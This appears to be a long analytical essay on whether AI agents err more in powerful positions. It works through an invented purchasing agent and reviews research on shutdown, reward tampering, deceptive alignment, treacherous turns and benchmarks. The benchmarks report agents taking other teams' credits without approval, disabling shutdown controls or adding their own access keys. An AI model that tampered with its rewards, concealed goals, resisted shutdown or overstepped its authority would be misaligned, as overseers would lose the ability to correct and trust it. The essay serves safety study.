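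The purchasing agent's behavior depends on which features of an order it learned to respond to. If it learned never to act against the interests of the people it buys for, then rewriting the rules on requests would resemble other things it wouldn't do. But it may have learned only that a checked order must pass the check, in which case controlling the invoice-checking agent wouldn't resemble anything it was taught to avoid. Small orders are consistent with both possibilities, so they don't show which one it learned.

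### What a request adds

In the shutdown theorem, shutting down is one of the agent's options, and nobody has to request it. Thorstad explains why a request could matter when he discusses another theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. The agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions on its preferences, the agent will reliably stop the person from pressing the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it shuts down.

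Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, which matters to an agent that wants good results for people. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring the request, whatever the outcome.

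Both reasons depend on the agent giving some weight to what people want. An agent that has learned a badly wrong goal may treat the finance director's message only as a warning that someone is about to turn it off. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He writes that his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. The reply seems fair for extreme cases, but an agent might cause a company trouble well before its behavior becomes that extreme.

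### When small changes are safe

If good conduct carries over to similar situations, that should be provable in some cases. Gunter and colleagues tried to prove it for shutdown. They represent shutdown as a set of *safe states* that the agent can't leave once it enters them, and ask whether an agent that reaches these states in one environment will also reach them in a slightly different one.

Their first theorem covers near-optimal agents whose goal the developers know. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. By the theorem, every sufficiently similar environment is then (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, subject to one condition. For example, if agents within 0.1 of the best value shut down in at most 20 steps on average, then agents within 0.05 of the best value in the new environment shut down in at most 21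 on average.

In Gunter and colleagues' measure of similarity, two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Two environments are close if every state in either one has a close counterpart in the other.

If a firm takes its agent from small orders to the annual budget through many such small changes, it must apply the theorem to each change, and each use halves ε. After ten uses, the theorem covers only agents that come within about 0.0001 of the best value, and a real agent is unlikely to be that good. The firm can make the changes even smaller so that ε shrinks less at each step, but it will then need more of them.

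The condition concerns states that look like shutdown but aren't. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment where every route to the shutdown state leads instead to a state they call "playing dead". The agent does almost nothing there, but at each step it has a small chance, δ, of leaving and carrying on. By their measure, this environment is almost identical to the original, but no near-optimal agent in it ever shuts down. If δ is 1 in 1,000, an observer watching for 100 steps has about a 90% chance of seeing the agent stay there throughout.

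In this construction, a real shutdown is no longer available, so the agent isn't choosing a fake one over it. The firm might create a similar situation if it suspends the agent's account but leaves a scheduled task that can reactivate it. The theorem rules out such cases by requiring a clear gap between the safe states and all others.

The second theorem is meant for agents with a fixed policy, including language models, and doesn't require anyone to know their goals. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers called embeddings, and its output can change only so fast as these numbers change. A small enough change in the environment therefore can't suddenly destroy the agent's chance of shutting down. With one safe state, the chance falls by less than

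T(1 + T) × size of the change

where T is roughly the number of steps before the agent has either shut down or ended up somewhere it never will. If T is 10 and the change has a size of 0.001, the chance falls by less than 0.11. If T is 100, the limit is about 10, which is useless because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

The change also grows with the number of states, so tiny shifts add up in a large environment. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too weak for practical use. They expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling testing from real use, and its embeddings for the two will be further apart. Developers can measure this distance directly.

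These guarantees also don't cover how the agent behaves before it shuts down. It may resist at first and shut down later, possibly too late. Giving every action a tiny chance of causing shutdown would make an environment meet the first definition of safety, but it wouldn't reduce the danger to anyone.

The stability results are compatible with the shutdown theorem because they apply to very different amounts of change. Raising an agent's spending limit from €500 to €510 probably changes little that matters to its decisions, while giving it control of the agent that checks its invoices may put it in situations entirely unlike those in its training. Most promotions fall in between, where neither result is enough to predict what will happen. The guarantee for near-optimal agents also requires developers to know the agent's goal, which they don't if it has learned the wrong one.

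### Keys and chests

An agent's training may also teach it to value a resource for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues observed this in a maze where an agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. The agent receives a reward only for opening chests. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels where that ratio was reversed.

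In a training level with 5 keys and 10 chests, every key opens another chest, so picking up keys is always worthwhile. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the level trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

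Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. The paper gives no figure for how often the agent made the mistake.

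Training would have done little to discourage extra key collecting even if keys had been plentiful. The agent's discount rate was 0.999, so a detour of 100 steps lowers the present value of the next chest by only about 10%. Such an error can persist through training if it reduces reward only slightly, and then reduce reward much more in a situation where the resource is easy to get.

The agent's goal doesn't quite meet the definition of a training-compatible goal, since an agent that wanted only keys would have no reason to open chests. In a related maze experiment, the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied within a region, unless that region was fairly large. Agents can evidently learn goals that their training rewards partly contradict. The range of goals an agent might learn is therefore wider in some ways than the training-compatible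 set, though the agent is far from equally likely to learn each goal in that set.

The experiment is relevant to power-seeking because keys are a resource. Instrumental convergence explains why an agent would want resources that help it reach its goal, but an agent that wants only 5 open chests should stop after 5 keys, and this one kept collecting them. Similarly, if money was tight throughout the purchasing agent's training, and every increase in its limit let it fill more orders, it might learn to value higher limits in themselves. It would then keep asking for more after it had all the money it could usefully spend. No firm has reported such a case, and keys in a maze give an agent no power over anyone, but the experiment shows how a learned goal could favour power even when more power serves no further purpose.

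### Two readings of a reward

In CoinRun, developers can separate the intended goal from the learned one by moving the coin in a few training levels. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe an ambiguity that is much harder to remove. If we give an agent a large reward to show that something about the world pleases us, it may conclude that we were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

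In the purchasing example, suppose the buyer enters a score for each order in a database, and a program passes that score to the agent as its reward. The agent could interpret its reward as depending on either the buyer's satisfaction or the number in the database. As long as only the buyer can edit the database, the best way to get a high score is to make good purchases, so both interpretations lead to the same orders. If the agent later gains permission to edit the database, making good purchases is still best under the first interpretation, but entering the highest score is best under the second.

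Thousands more small orders would not help the agent decide between them. By Bayes' rule,

P(number | data)/P(buyer | data) = P(number)/P(buyer) × P(data | number)/P(data | buyer)

Here "number" and "buyer" stand for the two readings. Both predict the same scores, so the last fraction is 1 and the agent's relative confidence in them doesn't change. Any exceptions favour the wrong reading. For example, if the buyer types 0 instead of 1 after a good order, the agent receives 0, as the "number" reading predicts.

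Even slight uncertainty can lead a patient agent to experiment. Suppose the agent expects to fill 10,000 more orders and earns an average of 0.9 points for each. Editing the database would earn it 1 point per order if the number counts and nothing if the buyer's satisfaction counts. The agent could edit the score for one order and see what happens. If the number counts, it gains 0.1 points on every order, or 1,000 in total. Otherwise, it loses 0.9 points once and goes back to work. The experiment is worthwhile on average even if the agent thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the number counts. Since the program passes on whatever the database contains, the experiment will succeed.

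These invented figures assume that nobody would notice or punish the edit. The firm could penalize such edits in training, for instance by letting the agent edit a simulated database and then correcting the score. But the agent could still learn a slightly different version of the wrong reading, in which the number that counts is the one left after any corrections. It would then have a reason to interfere only when it expected the change to last.

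The argument depends on what kind of agent training produces. Cohen and colleagues consider an advanced agent that learns about its goal from data and plans in an unknown environment, and they make several further assumptions. Turner's objection applies here too. Rewards adjust a network during training, but they may produce an agent that likes making good purchases and never wonders where its scores come from. Such an agent has no reason to experiment with the database. The argument is stronger for an agent that keeps learning from rewards while it is in use and is capable enough to investigate how those rewards reach it.

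In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded from the paper that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The ambiguity alone is not enough for this, because an agent could edit its scores and then do nothing else. To become dangerous, it would also need the motive and the means to protect its scores from people who might correct them.

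Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their main concerns about each. The remedies include making agents care only about immediate rewards, training them to imitate people, making them averse to risk and having them infer people's goals from behaviour. Relying on immediate rewards may not work, because in experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, selection between learners sometimes favoured those that invested in the future anyway. The firm could also deny its agent access to the database. The two readings would then agree for as long as the agent had no other way to influence the scores, such as assigning work to the person who enters them.

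## Whether errors are worst where the agent is most dangerous

According to the argument, goal misgeneralization is worst where the agent has the most power. Each error there does more harm, almost by definition. But the agent might not err more often there, even if every powerful position were unfamiliar, because that depends on how it behaves.

### An example with three levels of power

Suppose the purchasing agent makes some decisions with little power, such as ordering screws, some with a moderate amount, such as choosing a default supplier, and some with a lot, such as signing long contracts. The unit of harm is the cost of one wrong box of screws, and all the numbers are invented.

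| Power | Share of decisions | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1% | 1 | 0.006 |
| Middle | 30% | 5% | 10 | 0.15 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 20 |

The last column is the product of the other three, and its total, about 20.2, is the expected harm per decision. If the agent made errors at its average rate of 4.1% at every level of power, the expected harm would be about 4.2.

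The difference of about 16 is the covariance between the error rate and the harm per error, which measures how far errors are concentrated in the decisions where they cost most:

average of (error rate × harm) = average error rate × average harm + covariance

If the error rate at high power were 1% instead of 20%, the expected harm would be about 1.2. The average error rate would be 2.2%, and an agent with that rate at every level of power would cause an expected harm of about 2.3. The covariance is negative in this case because the agent errs less often where errors do more harm.

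Even so, high-power decisions would account for about 87% of the harm. Their share would fall below half only if the agent got fewer than about 1 in 640 of them wrong. So finding that most of the harm comes from powerful positions doesn't show that the agent misbehaves more often in them, since each error there may simply do more harm.

The firm also can't tell an expected harm of 20.2 from one of 4.2 by looking at the average error rate, which is 4.1% in both cases. It has to measure errors separately at each level of power, and it has the fewest examples of high-power decisions. Power-seeking adds to the harm by making the agent face such decisions more often. If the agent's requests for larger budgets raised the share of high-power decisions from 10% to 30%, replacing low-power ones, the expected harm would roughly triple to 60.2 with the same error rates.

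### When competence fails too

An agent in an unfamiliar position may become clumsy as well as misguided, which makes it worse at pursuing a wrong goal. Suppose the purchasing agent needs 20 successful steps to gain lasting control over the firm's invoice checks. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the plan in 36% of attempts. At 80%, it does so in about 1%. Clumsiness therefore protects the firm against long plans, but it doesn't protect against single costly mistakes, such as signing a ruinous contract, which takes only one step and which a clumsy agent may do by accident.

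Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is consistent. Suppose the firm needs 100 boxes of screws. One agent orders 110 every time, and another orders either 90 or 110 with equal probability. Both have a mean squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all *bias*, a consistent deviation from the right answer. The second agent's average order is exactly right, so its error is all *variance*. In general,

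error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

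Longer reasoning is also a sign of a harder question, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

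Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, writing on LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He points out that the measure is a ratio and doesn't reflect the size of the errors. A model that rarely makes errors could score close to 1 because the few it makes are random, but that wouldn't show that it can't pursue a goal. He also notes that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones, and that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can reliably solve difficult problems over long periods.

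In a reply, the paper's side accepted some of this, saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that the study measured only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the difference between shorter and longer attempts. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can justify more. The difference would then come from the questions rather than the models.

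The study is still some evidence that accidents will be common when agents do long and difficult work, such as managing an annual budget. It is much weaker evidence that wrong goals will be rare. All the tasks used to calculate error-incoherence had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously flawed reward. They worry that bias would dominate if the training objective were badly specified. None of the tasks tested a model in a situation where two goals that had led to the same behavior in training called for different behavior, as happened in CoinRun. An agent that runs to the right wherever the coin is fails almost entirely through bias.

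A wrong goal can also look like variance. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to avoid disputes. In one run it rewrites the rules on requests, and in another it tells the invoice-checking agent to stop flagging mismatches. Someone who compares only these actions will find them inconsistent, even though both runs end with the same number of disputes.

So some errors in powerful positions will probably be accidents, which may do less harm than a competently pursued wrong goal. If three quarters of the high-power errors in the earlier example were blunders that each did 200 units of harm, and the rest still did 1,000, the expected harm would fall from 20.2 to 8.2, but high-power decisions would still cause nearly all of it.

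Repeating the work can reduce accidents. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The purchasing agent could similarly draft a contract ten times and compare the drafts before signing. But it can't sign the contract ten times and average the results. And if it has the wrong goal, all ten drafts may serve that goal.

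### An agent that is unsure of its goal

An agent might also avoid errors in unfamiliar positions by recognizing that it doesn't know what its developers want there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to build such an agent. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the robot only on dirt and grass. If it later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

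The proposed robot instead treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It works as follows:

1. The robot assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the places where she tested it.
2. For each goal she might really have, it calculates how good that behaviour would have been, and gives more weight to goals that it served well.
3. Goals that differ only in how they value lava get the same support from this evidence, because there was no lava in the tests.
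4. The robot draws a sample of the goals that remain plausible, and chooses the route with the best worst-case result across the sample.

The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

The last step is important because averaging over the goals could still send the robot into the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A detour takes eight steps, so it is worth 2. A shortcut takes four steps but crosses one patch of lava, so it is worth 6 plus whatever Alice thinks of lava. The robot considers three values for lava equally likely:

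| Value of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 16 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| −10 | −4 | 2 |

The shortcut is worth 6 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average will cross the lava, while one that considers the worst case will take the detour.

This resembles Krakovna and Kramar's idea that training leaves many goals open, except that the agent accounts for uncertainty about its own goals when it plans. In simulated grids with no lava in training and 5% lava in the tests, robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that optimized the literal reward.

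Avoiding lava was harder when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had learned to recognize dirt, grass and targets. Such a classifier can label lava as a target, which leaves the robot no reason to be cautious. The purchasing agent could have the same problem if a request for a larger budget looked like any other form it had filled in.

### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would go around "a giant pot of gold" just as it goes around lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper that builds on the method, describes several ways to be cautious. These include planning for the worst case, either in each state or over a whole route, and comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point. In the original method, a robot that uses its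 starting position as the reference point tends to stay there when the plausible goals conflict strongly.

An agent in a powerful position can cause harm by doing nothing. If the purchasing agent manages the only contract for a vital part and can't decide whether to renew it, the contract may expire and the factory may stop.

An agent can avoid some of these losses by asking a human. Suppose the purchasing agent receives offers from 100 unfamiliar suppliers. Accepting them would save the firm €1,000 each in 95 cases and lose it €10,000 each in the other five. The firm gains €45,000 if the agent accepts every offer and nothing if it refuses them all. If a human buyer can identify the bad offers at a cost of €50 per question, the firm gains €90,000 when the agent asks about every offer.

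Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking only a few questions. They note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour, which works only if the agent can recover from all its mistakes. In their model, the agent's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. Small risks therefore compound quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

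Their general result is that any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor questions or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof has to balance how often the agent asks, how often it makes errors and how large the errors are. It also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

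These results suggest that power doesn't have to increase the error rate if an agent can recognize unfamiliar situations and someone can tell it what to do. A firm can usually find a good buyer to answer questions about contracts, but it would have more trouble finding a mentor for a position that nobody has held.

### When caution favours keeping control

Uncertainty about a goal could also give an agent a reason to stay in charge. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with the hope that an uncertain agent will accept being switched off because the people who switch it off know more about the right goal than it does. In a hypothetical version, the purchasing agent doesn't know whether the firm cares more about cheap parts or quick delivery.

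| What the agent does | How well it serves the firm's real goal |
|---|---|
| Follows a compromise between the two goals | 4 |
| Shuts down and leaves purchasing to a human buyer who knows the goal | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 10 |

With only the first two options, the agent prefers to shut down. But if it expects to learn the right goal by watching the buyer, it does better to avoid shutdown until it has learned enough. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to accept shutdown. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start.

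If the agent would end up with the right goal, this might be acceptable. Arbital's concern is that the agent could learn everything it can and still settle on the wrong goal, because its developers gave it the wrong method for interpreting the evidence. For example, an agent that judged what the firm wants by how few complaints it received would become more confident in the wrong goal as it learned more. The argument also assumes that resisting has little downside for the agent. If people would respond by shutting down the whole purchasing system, the human buyer might again be the agent's better option.

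*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) is more optimistic. It conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Someone about to switch an agent off fits this exception, because they threaten almost anything the agent might want to do itself. So even if the conjecture is right about most of the agent's dealings with people, it may not rule out resistance to shutdown.

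Caution about resources raises a related problem. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before, so that even a misaligned system would prefer a modest, fairly reliable payment to a risky rebellion. It suggests the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures how strongly it dislikes risk. However much wealth it gains, its utility never exceeds 1. If α is 0.01, the system prefers a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

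Increasing α makes the system less willing to attempt a risky rebellion, but more willing to steal small amounts when it is almost sure to get away with it. Forethought compares the 51% chance of $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10.

| Risk aversion α | Expected utility of cooperating | Expected utility of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

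At the higher level of caution, the system steals the $10. A very cautious purchasing agent might also secure a small reserve fund that nobody else can use, because it is more certain of keeping the fund than of getting next year's budget.

This method also stops working when an agent is nearly certain to win a rebellion, because the agent cooperates only if it thinks being paid for cooperating is more likely than winning. Forethought acknowledges that extremely powerful systems might not meet this condition, and argues that people should make agreements with less powerful ones first. Risk aversion may therefore lower the rate of serious misbehaviour among moderately powerful agents but do little among the most powerful.

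### Concealed goals

An agent may also behave well until it gains power because it has a *concealed goal*, one it doesn't act on until it expects to succeed. The change in behavior can look exactly like goal misgeneralization, but the agent understands its situation correctly both before and after gaining power, and pursues the same goal throughout.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann explain how training could preserve such a goal. An agent that understands its own training has two reasons to earn high rewards, whatever its goal. Its supervisors will be more likely to trust and use it, and the learning algorithm will be less likely to change its goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use the term *deceptive alignment* for behaviour that earns high rewards mainly for these reasons.

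An agent needs some patience to hide a wrong goal during training. Suppose it can earn 1 unit by its own standard by misbehaving now, but its developers will then notice and train the goal away. If it instead behaves well for the remaining 100 steps of training, it can earn 1 unit at every step afterwards. With a discount rate γ, waiting is worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.0003, so the agent misbehaves now and loses the goal. For γ = 0.99 it is about 37, so the agent waits and keeps the goal through training.

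An agent that conceals its aims may suddenly misbehave much more as its power grows. If it gains 1 unit from a successful attempt to take control and loses 9 if someone stops it, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. The agent may behave perfectly until its power is high, then misbehave whenever it can. Average error rates measured at low and moderate power would give no warning of this.

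In Arbital's example of the system that makes people smile, the agent starts with an ordinary wrong goal and later begins to conceal it. After the programmers stop it from tickling people, the system works out that they would also object to heroin and would change its goal again. It expects to produce more "happiness" in the long run if it keeps its present goal, so for now it gives no one heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can.

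The full version of Arbital's inequality for "more options, more problems" compares what the programmers and the AI expect at different times. As before, V > 0 means the outcome is better than having no AI, and π₁ and π₂ are the AI's earlier and later policies.

| Who expects what | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers at first, from π₁ | V > 0 | V > 0 |
| The AI at first, from π₁ | V > 0 | V < 0 |
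| The AI later, from π₂ | V < 0 | V < 0 |

The two cases differ only in what the AI expected at first. In a *treacherous turn*, it already knew that its policy would end badly for people. Good early results can't rule this out, because the AI may expect them to continue only until it is powerful enough to act differently. Arbital's more detailed version allows for this by comparing the value of the outcome up to the turn, which may be high, with its value over the whole future.

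### Telling the two apart

The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If the purchasing agent misunderstands what its goal requires when it runs the budget, the firm can train it on simulated budgets, but if it is hiding a goal, that training may only teach it to behave well in simulations.

Developers could look for a difference by separately varying how familiar a position is and whether the agent thinks it can get away with misbehaving. The table shows what each explanation predicts in a simple case.

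| Position | Misgeneralized goal | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with close checks | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Familiar, with little chance of being stopped | Behaves well | Misbehaves |
| Unfamiliar, with close checks | Misbehaves | Behaves well |
| Unfamiliar, with little chance of being stopped | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |

A real failure in a powerful position probably belongs in the bottom row, where both explanations predict the same thing. Such a position is often new to the agent and may also give it influence over the people or programs that check it. We would therefore learn little about the cause from a single incident there. We would learn more if the purchasing agent misbehaved on a small, familiar order that it had reason to think nobody would check.

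This test isn't conclusive, because an agent can learn to respond to checks without having any plan. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Likewise, if the purchasing agent learned only to pass the buyer's checks, it might misbehave on unchecked orders out of habit.

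The firm could distinguish such a habit from planning by using a sign of oversight that never appeared in training, such as an email saying that an auditor will review all of last month's orders. An agent that only responds to familiar signs should ignore the email, while one that thinks ahead about being caught should become more careful. An agent with a harmless goal might also become more careful, so the firm would have to look at which actions it gave up.

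Evidence about what the agent expected would be more direct. Written reasoning or internal representations showing that it had predicted the firm's objections months before it took control of the invoice checks would suggest concealment, while signs that it had expected the firm to be pleased would suggest misgeneralization. Arbital warns, though, that an AI might also be able to hide internal evidence from its programmers.

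The agent's response to correction can help too. If the firm penalizes one way of suppressing disputes and the agent openly tries another, it probably isn't hiding anything. If all its misconduct stops at once, it may have learned either the right goal or what the firm can detect. The firm can't tell which until the agent meets an opportunity for misconduct that the agent believes is real.

### Errors that can still be undone

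How much harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can correct it in time. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In such situations, Christiano argues, developers don't need to worry much about unfamiliar inputs. When the inputs change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it on the decisions it actually faces, and the total loss from adapting is small. This works only if the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people, and if developers judge the new decisions correctly. Retraining won't help, for example, if the buyer approves the agent's bad orders.

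Christiano makes the idea precise with two numbers. The largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards, is ρ (rho). The delay k is the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on what happened. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T

compared with an AI that has the right goal. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

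For small orders, suppose a mistake costs at most €20 and the firm retrains the agent after every 20 orders, so ρk is €400. Leaving out the constant, the limit on the total loss is €200,000 after 250,000 orders, or €0.80 per order. After a million orders it is €400,000, or €0.40 per order, so the limit on the average loss falls as the agent keeps working. Now suppose the agent signs contracts that can each lose the firm €5 million. Even if the firm retrains it after every contract, a single mistake can cost too much, however low the average loss eventually falls.

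Christiano notes that mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. He also divides the alignment problem into two parts, the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes. Carlsmith's dangerous inputs belong with catastrophes.

Gaining power can increase both ρ and k. The purchasing agent can do more damage with a larger budget, and if it also controls the invoice-checking agent, the firm will take longer to notice the damage. A position can therefore become high-stakes even if the largest possible contract stays the same size.

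The firm can also lower the stakes without improving the agent's goal. Suppose it can cancel any contract within 14 days but audits contracts only every 90 days. If the agent signs a bad contract at a random time between audits, the firm has a 16% chance of finding it in time to cancel. With weekly audits, the firm would audit every contract in time to cancel it.

The benefit can be large. In the example with three levels of power, suppose the firm can reverse 90% of the high-power errors, and reversing an error reduces its harm from 1,000 to 50. The average harm per high-power error then falls to 145, and the expected harm per decision falls from 20.2 to about 3.1, even though the agent still gets 20% of its high-power decisions wrong.

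Small, reversible decisions can still add up to a loss of control. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could do great damage there if people don't understand what the pieces are for. The purchasing agent might remove one minor approval step each month, and a manager could easily reverse each change. But if every change looks like a sensible way to save time, nobody will have a reason to reverse it, and after three years the firm may no longer have the staff or records to run purchasing without the agent.

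## What tests and incidents with language-model agents show

The purchasing agent is invented, but researchers have tested real language-model agents in similar office jobs. In these tests, the agent usually works through a command line, where it can read files and run programs. The researchers record whether it takes resources it isn't entitled to, gets around controls or prevents its own shutdown. Most of this evidence concerns the premise that power is useful for many goals. To test the whole argument, an experiment would also have to vary how much power the agent has and how familiar it is with its position.

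### Taking another team's credits

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks that an agent can approach by an official route or a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include overriding a maintenance stop, using an account with higher priority, and disabling the controls that will shut down the computer the agent is working on.

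Ten models each ran three times on eight versions of each of the seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash (17.3% of its runs) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (16.7%), account for 57 of these cases. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of their runs, and none exceeded 6.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the tasks, including the one about credits, account for 73 of the 86 cases.

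The rate depended heavily on the version of the task. The paper gives counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The other counts below are calculated from the total and the differences it reports.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden (baseline) | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Forbidden, success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
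| Forbidden, success described as critical and the stakes as existential | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Two versions permitted the shortcut, so 18 of the 86 cases were not violations. But those two versions give the best evidence that the agents treated extra resources and control as a means of completing the task, because use of the shortcut fell from 17 runs to 1 when it no longer helped. By contrast, the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

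Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In a later review, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In two runs of the credits task, the team was still 500 credits short after scaling down its services. In one, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could settle the matter later. In the other, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Agents took no shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs with a blocked route.

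Simple instructions greatly reduced the number of shortcuts. The researchers repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in only 4 of 18 when the prompt reminded them to report obstacles, when it stated the specific rule, and when the task included an approved way to report that it was blocked. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a firm can prevent many violations by telling its agent that it is allowed to fail.

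The benchmark provides less evidence about power as the argument defines it. The agent that took 500 credits used them to cover a shortfall and had no later task in which they could have given it more options. The researchers set all the goals, so the results also don't show that agents with very different final goals seek the same resources. The experiment comes closest to varying an agent's authority in the version that permits a shortcut. But an agent that uses a permitted shortcut isn't misusing its authority, so the higher rate in that version doesn't show that power makes agents behave worse.

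### Agents with administrator rights

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave their agents considerable power from the start by making them administrators of a simulated Linux computer. They counted an action as power-seeking if the agent acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. For example, an agent setting up secure logins might also add its own key so it can always get back in.

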